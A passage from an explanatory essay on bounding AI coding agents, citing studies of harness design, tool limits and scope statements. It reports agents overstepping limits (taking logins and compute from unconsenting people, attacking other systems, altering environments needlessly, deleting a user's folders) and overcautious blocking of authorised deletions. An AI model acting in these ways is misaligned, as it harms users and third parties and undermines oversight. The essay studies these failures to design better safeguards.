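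The tests changed the harness and the instructions together, so they don't show which mattered more. OpenAI's report also calls the harness Codex in one passage and ChatGPT in another. A hundredfold reduction may not be enough at a large scale. If agents had attacked other systems in 10 percent of runs before the change, they would still do so in about 100 of every 100,000 runs after it.

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked at tools in more detail, using 7,400 small coding tasks they had built to measure 11 kinds of misbehaviour. These included changing the wrong files, failing to read necessary ones and altering the computing environment without need. When asked to run or test a program, Gemini 2.5 Flash altered the environment unnecessarily in 53 percent of cases under the OpenHands harness, 11 percent under smolagents and 5 percent under Agno. Do and colleagues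 also traced some unwanted file changes in OpenHands to a tool that both reads and writes files, so an agent can write even when its task only requires reading.

They then tested a remedy called Code-Kit, which provides tools with narrow powers, such as one that can change only a single function. A second model reads each task and gives the agent only the rules and tools it needs. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash misbehaved on average across all 11 measures and how often it altered the environment unnecessarily.

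| Setup | Average, smolagents | Average, OpenHands | Environment altered, smolagents | Environment altered, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 12.8% | 18.2% | 6.5% | 26.2% |
| Written rules added | 13.0% | 17.0% | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| Special tools added | 10.5% | 15.8% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| Code-Kit | 6.1% | 12.3% | 7.4% | 16.4% |

Code-Kit reduced the average by 52 percent in smolagents and 32 percent in OpenHands. Do and colleagues conclude that developers need to change what agents can do, because written rules alone gave inconsistent results. The averages support this, but they also include ordinary failures such as invalid code and unfinished tasks. The environment measure is closer to what might happen when a package server is down, but its results are less clear. On that measure, Code-Kit did slightly worse than the original harness in smolagents, and written rules alone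 produced most of the improvement in OpenHands.

Code-Kit also left the agents' ordinary editor and command line in place, so the agents could bypass the special tools. For the library update, a tool that only installs packages from the company's server would do little good unless the network also blocked the agent from downloading them from other sources with another command.

### When limits get in the way

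Even well-designed limits have drawbacks. Under Davidovich and colleagues' strictest rules, the success rates of all 12 models fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, partly because of the seven impossible tasks, and the average cost per task rose by 16 to 167 percent. Model rankings on unrestricted tests poorly predicted how much the rules affected each model. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost per task rose the most.

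A limit can also block work the user has authorised, which happened in three of Yan's 30 cases. Users of the Codex desktop app had granted full access and turned off approval requests, but the app still refused to delete files they had explicitly told the agent to delete. It gave only "blocked by policy" as the reason. A hidden setting for the task had overridden the visible one, and with approval requests off, the users could not approve the deletion. One user reverse-engineered the app to find the setting responsible.

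Yan recommends that a system give a stable reason when it blocks an authorised action, and let the user approve exactly that action on the spot. Yan's three cases show how an overly strict system can encourage workarounds, but not how often this happens, because Yan chose well-documented cases. A user who can't approve one deletion may disable the protection altogether, much as nurses bypassed a scanner that kept them from giving the right medicine. Developers who add a prohibition after every incident may also repeat the pattern Reason described, in which the rules gradually forbid actions that the work still requires.

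Boundary contracts have a similar weakness. Some of the failures in Eun and colleagues' study occurred because the contract was too narrow. If version 4.2 of the library renames a function, the agent has to edit every file that uses the old name, and a contract written before anyone noticed the change may forbid those edits.

Clearly stated limits can also hide poor judgement. Qu and colleagues tested three models in Claude Code on 76 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the request stated what the user had consented to. Without that statement, the share of runs that went out of bounds rose from 0 to 17.1 percent for one model, and by 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points for the others. They argue that when the scope is spelled out, the task tests whether a model can match text rather than whether it has good judgement. In a broader set of tasks that also varied in other ways, the effect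 was only 2.6 points for the one model they checked.

Stating the scope makes crossings less likely, so the developer with the library update has good reason to do it. But someone evaluating the agent has reason to leave some limits out. An agent that obeys a ban on other websites might still take the library from a colleague's folder because nobody mentioned folders. A test that gives the company's reason for the ban but doesn't mention the folder would show whether the agent can apply that reason to a new case.

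### Room to improvise

*Agency is the New Resilience*, an essay from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, argues that agents are useful because they respond intelligently to unexpected conditions. It describes how an agent can correct and resend a rejected request, look for a file that has moved, or notice that an error response contains the information it needed. The essay recommends helping agents do this by giving detailed errors, labelling resources clearly, and reporting what succeeded when an operation partly fails.

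The methods agents use to improvise can take them outside the limits set for them, although the essay assumes they will stay within those limits. While looking for a missing file, Jha and colleagues' agent downloaded everything a researcher had published on GitHub. Correcting a request is usually harmless if the agent still asks for the same thing from the same place. Looking elsewhere needs more care, because the agent may not know who owns what it finds.

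Davidovich and colleagues' results show that agents can improvise inside an enforced boundary. On one task, building a compiler, Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna kept its success rate at about 84 percent under the strictest rules, although the median cost of a run nearly tripled. When it could not use the normal route, it usually built the missing tools or found permitted substitutes. This persistence was useful because the environment prevented the dangerous alternatives.

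Woods uses the term graceful extensibility for a system's ability to stretch when a surprise takes it beyond what its designers prepared for. Every worker, team or machine can cope with only so much variation. A brittle system works well up to its limit and then suddenly fails, whereas a gracefully extensible one detects that it is running out of options and finds more while it still has some, often with help from others. For example, an emergency department can call in staff and borrow beds before its last bed is full, because after that it would have no room for the next patient and nobody free to find any.

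OpenAI's agents in July were very good at stretching in one sense, because they found logins, computing resources and help from other agents when their permitted routes ran out. But they took many of these resources from people who had not agreed to lend them. A safe way to let an agent adapt would have to give it more options without letting it burden others or put them at risk.

For the library update, the copy of the project gives the agent some of this room. The agent can try several compatible versions there, adapt the code to version 4.2 in advance, or draft its own fix for the security flaw. A person then reviews the result before it reaches the real project. The agent's actions should also be reversible. In one of Yan's cases, a Claude Code agent failed to move some folders and then deleted the originals, and the user lost five project directories. Earlier in the session, the agent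 had moved files to the trash, where the user could have recovered them.

The agent should also ask for help before it runs out of permitted options. If the server is still down after the second retry and the machine has no copy, the agent can tell the developer that one retry remains and keep preparing the code while it waits. This gives the developer time to find another approved source.

Sometimes the agent will need a wider boundary. Eun and colleagues consider three policies: forbid any change, let the agent ask another agent or a person to approve an extension, or let it extend the boundary itself and record why. They did not test which works best. For the library update, the agent could reasonably extend its own boundary to another file in the disposable copy, but it should need a person's approval to use a new download site. Approving the site for this update alone would keep the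 exception from becoming permanent. If agents keep asking for the same extension, the developer should reconsider the original boundary.
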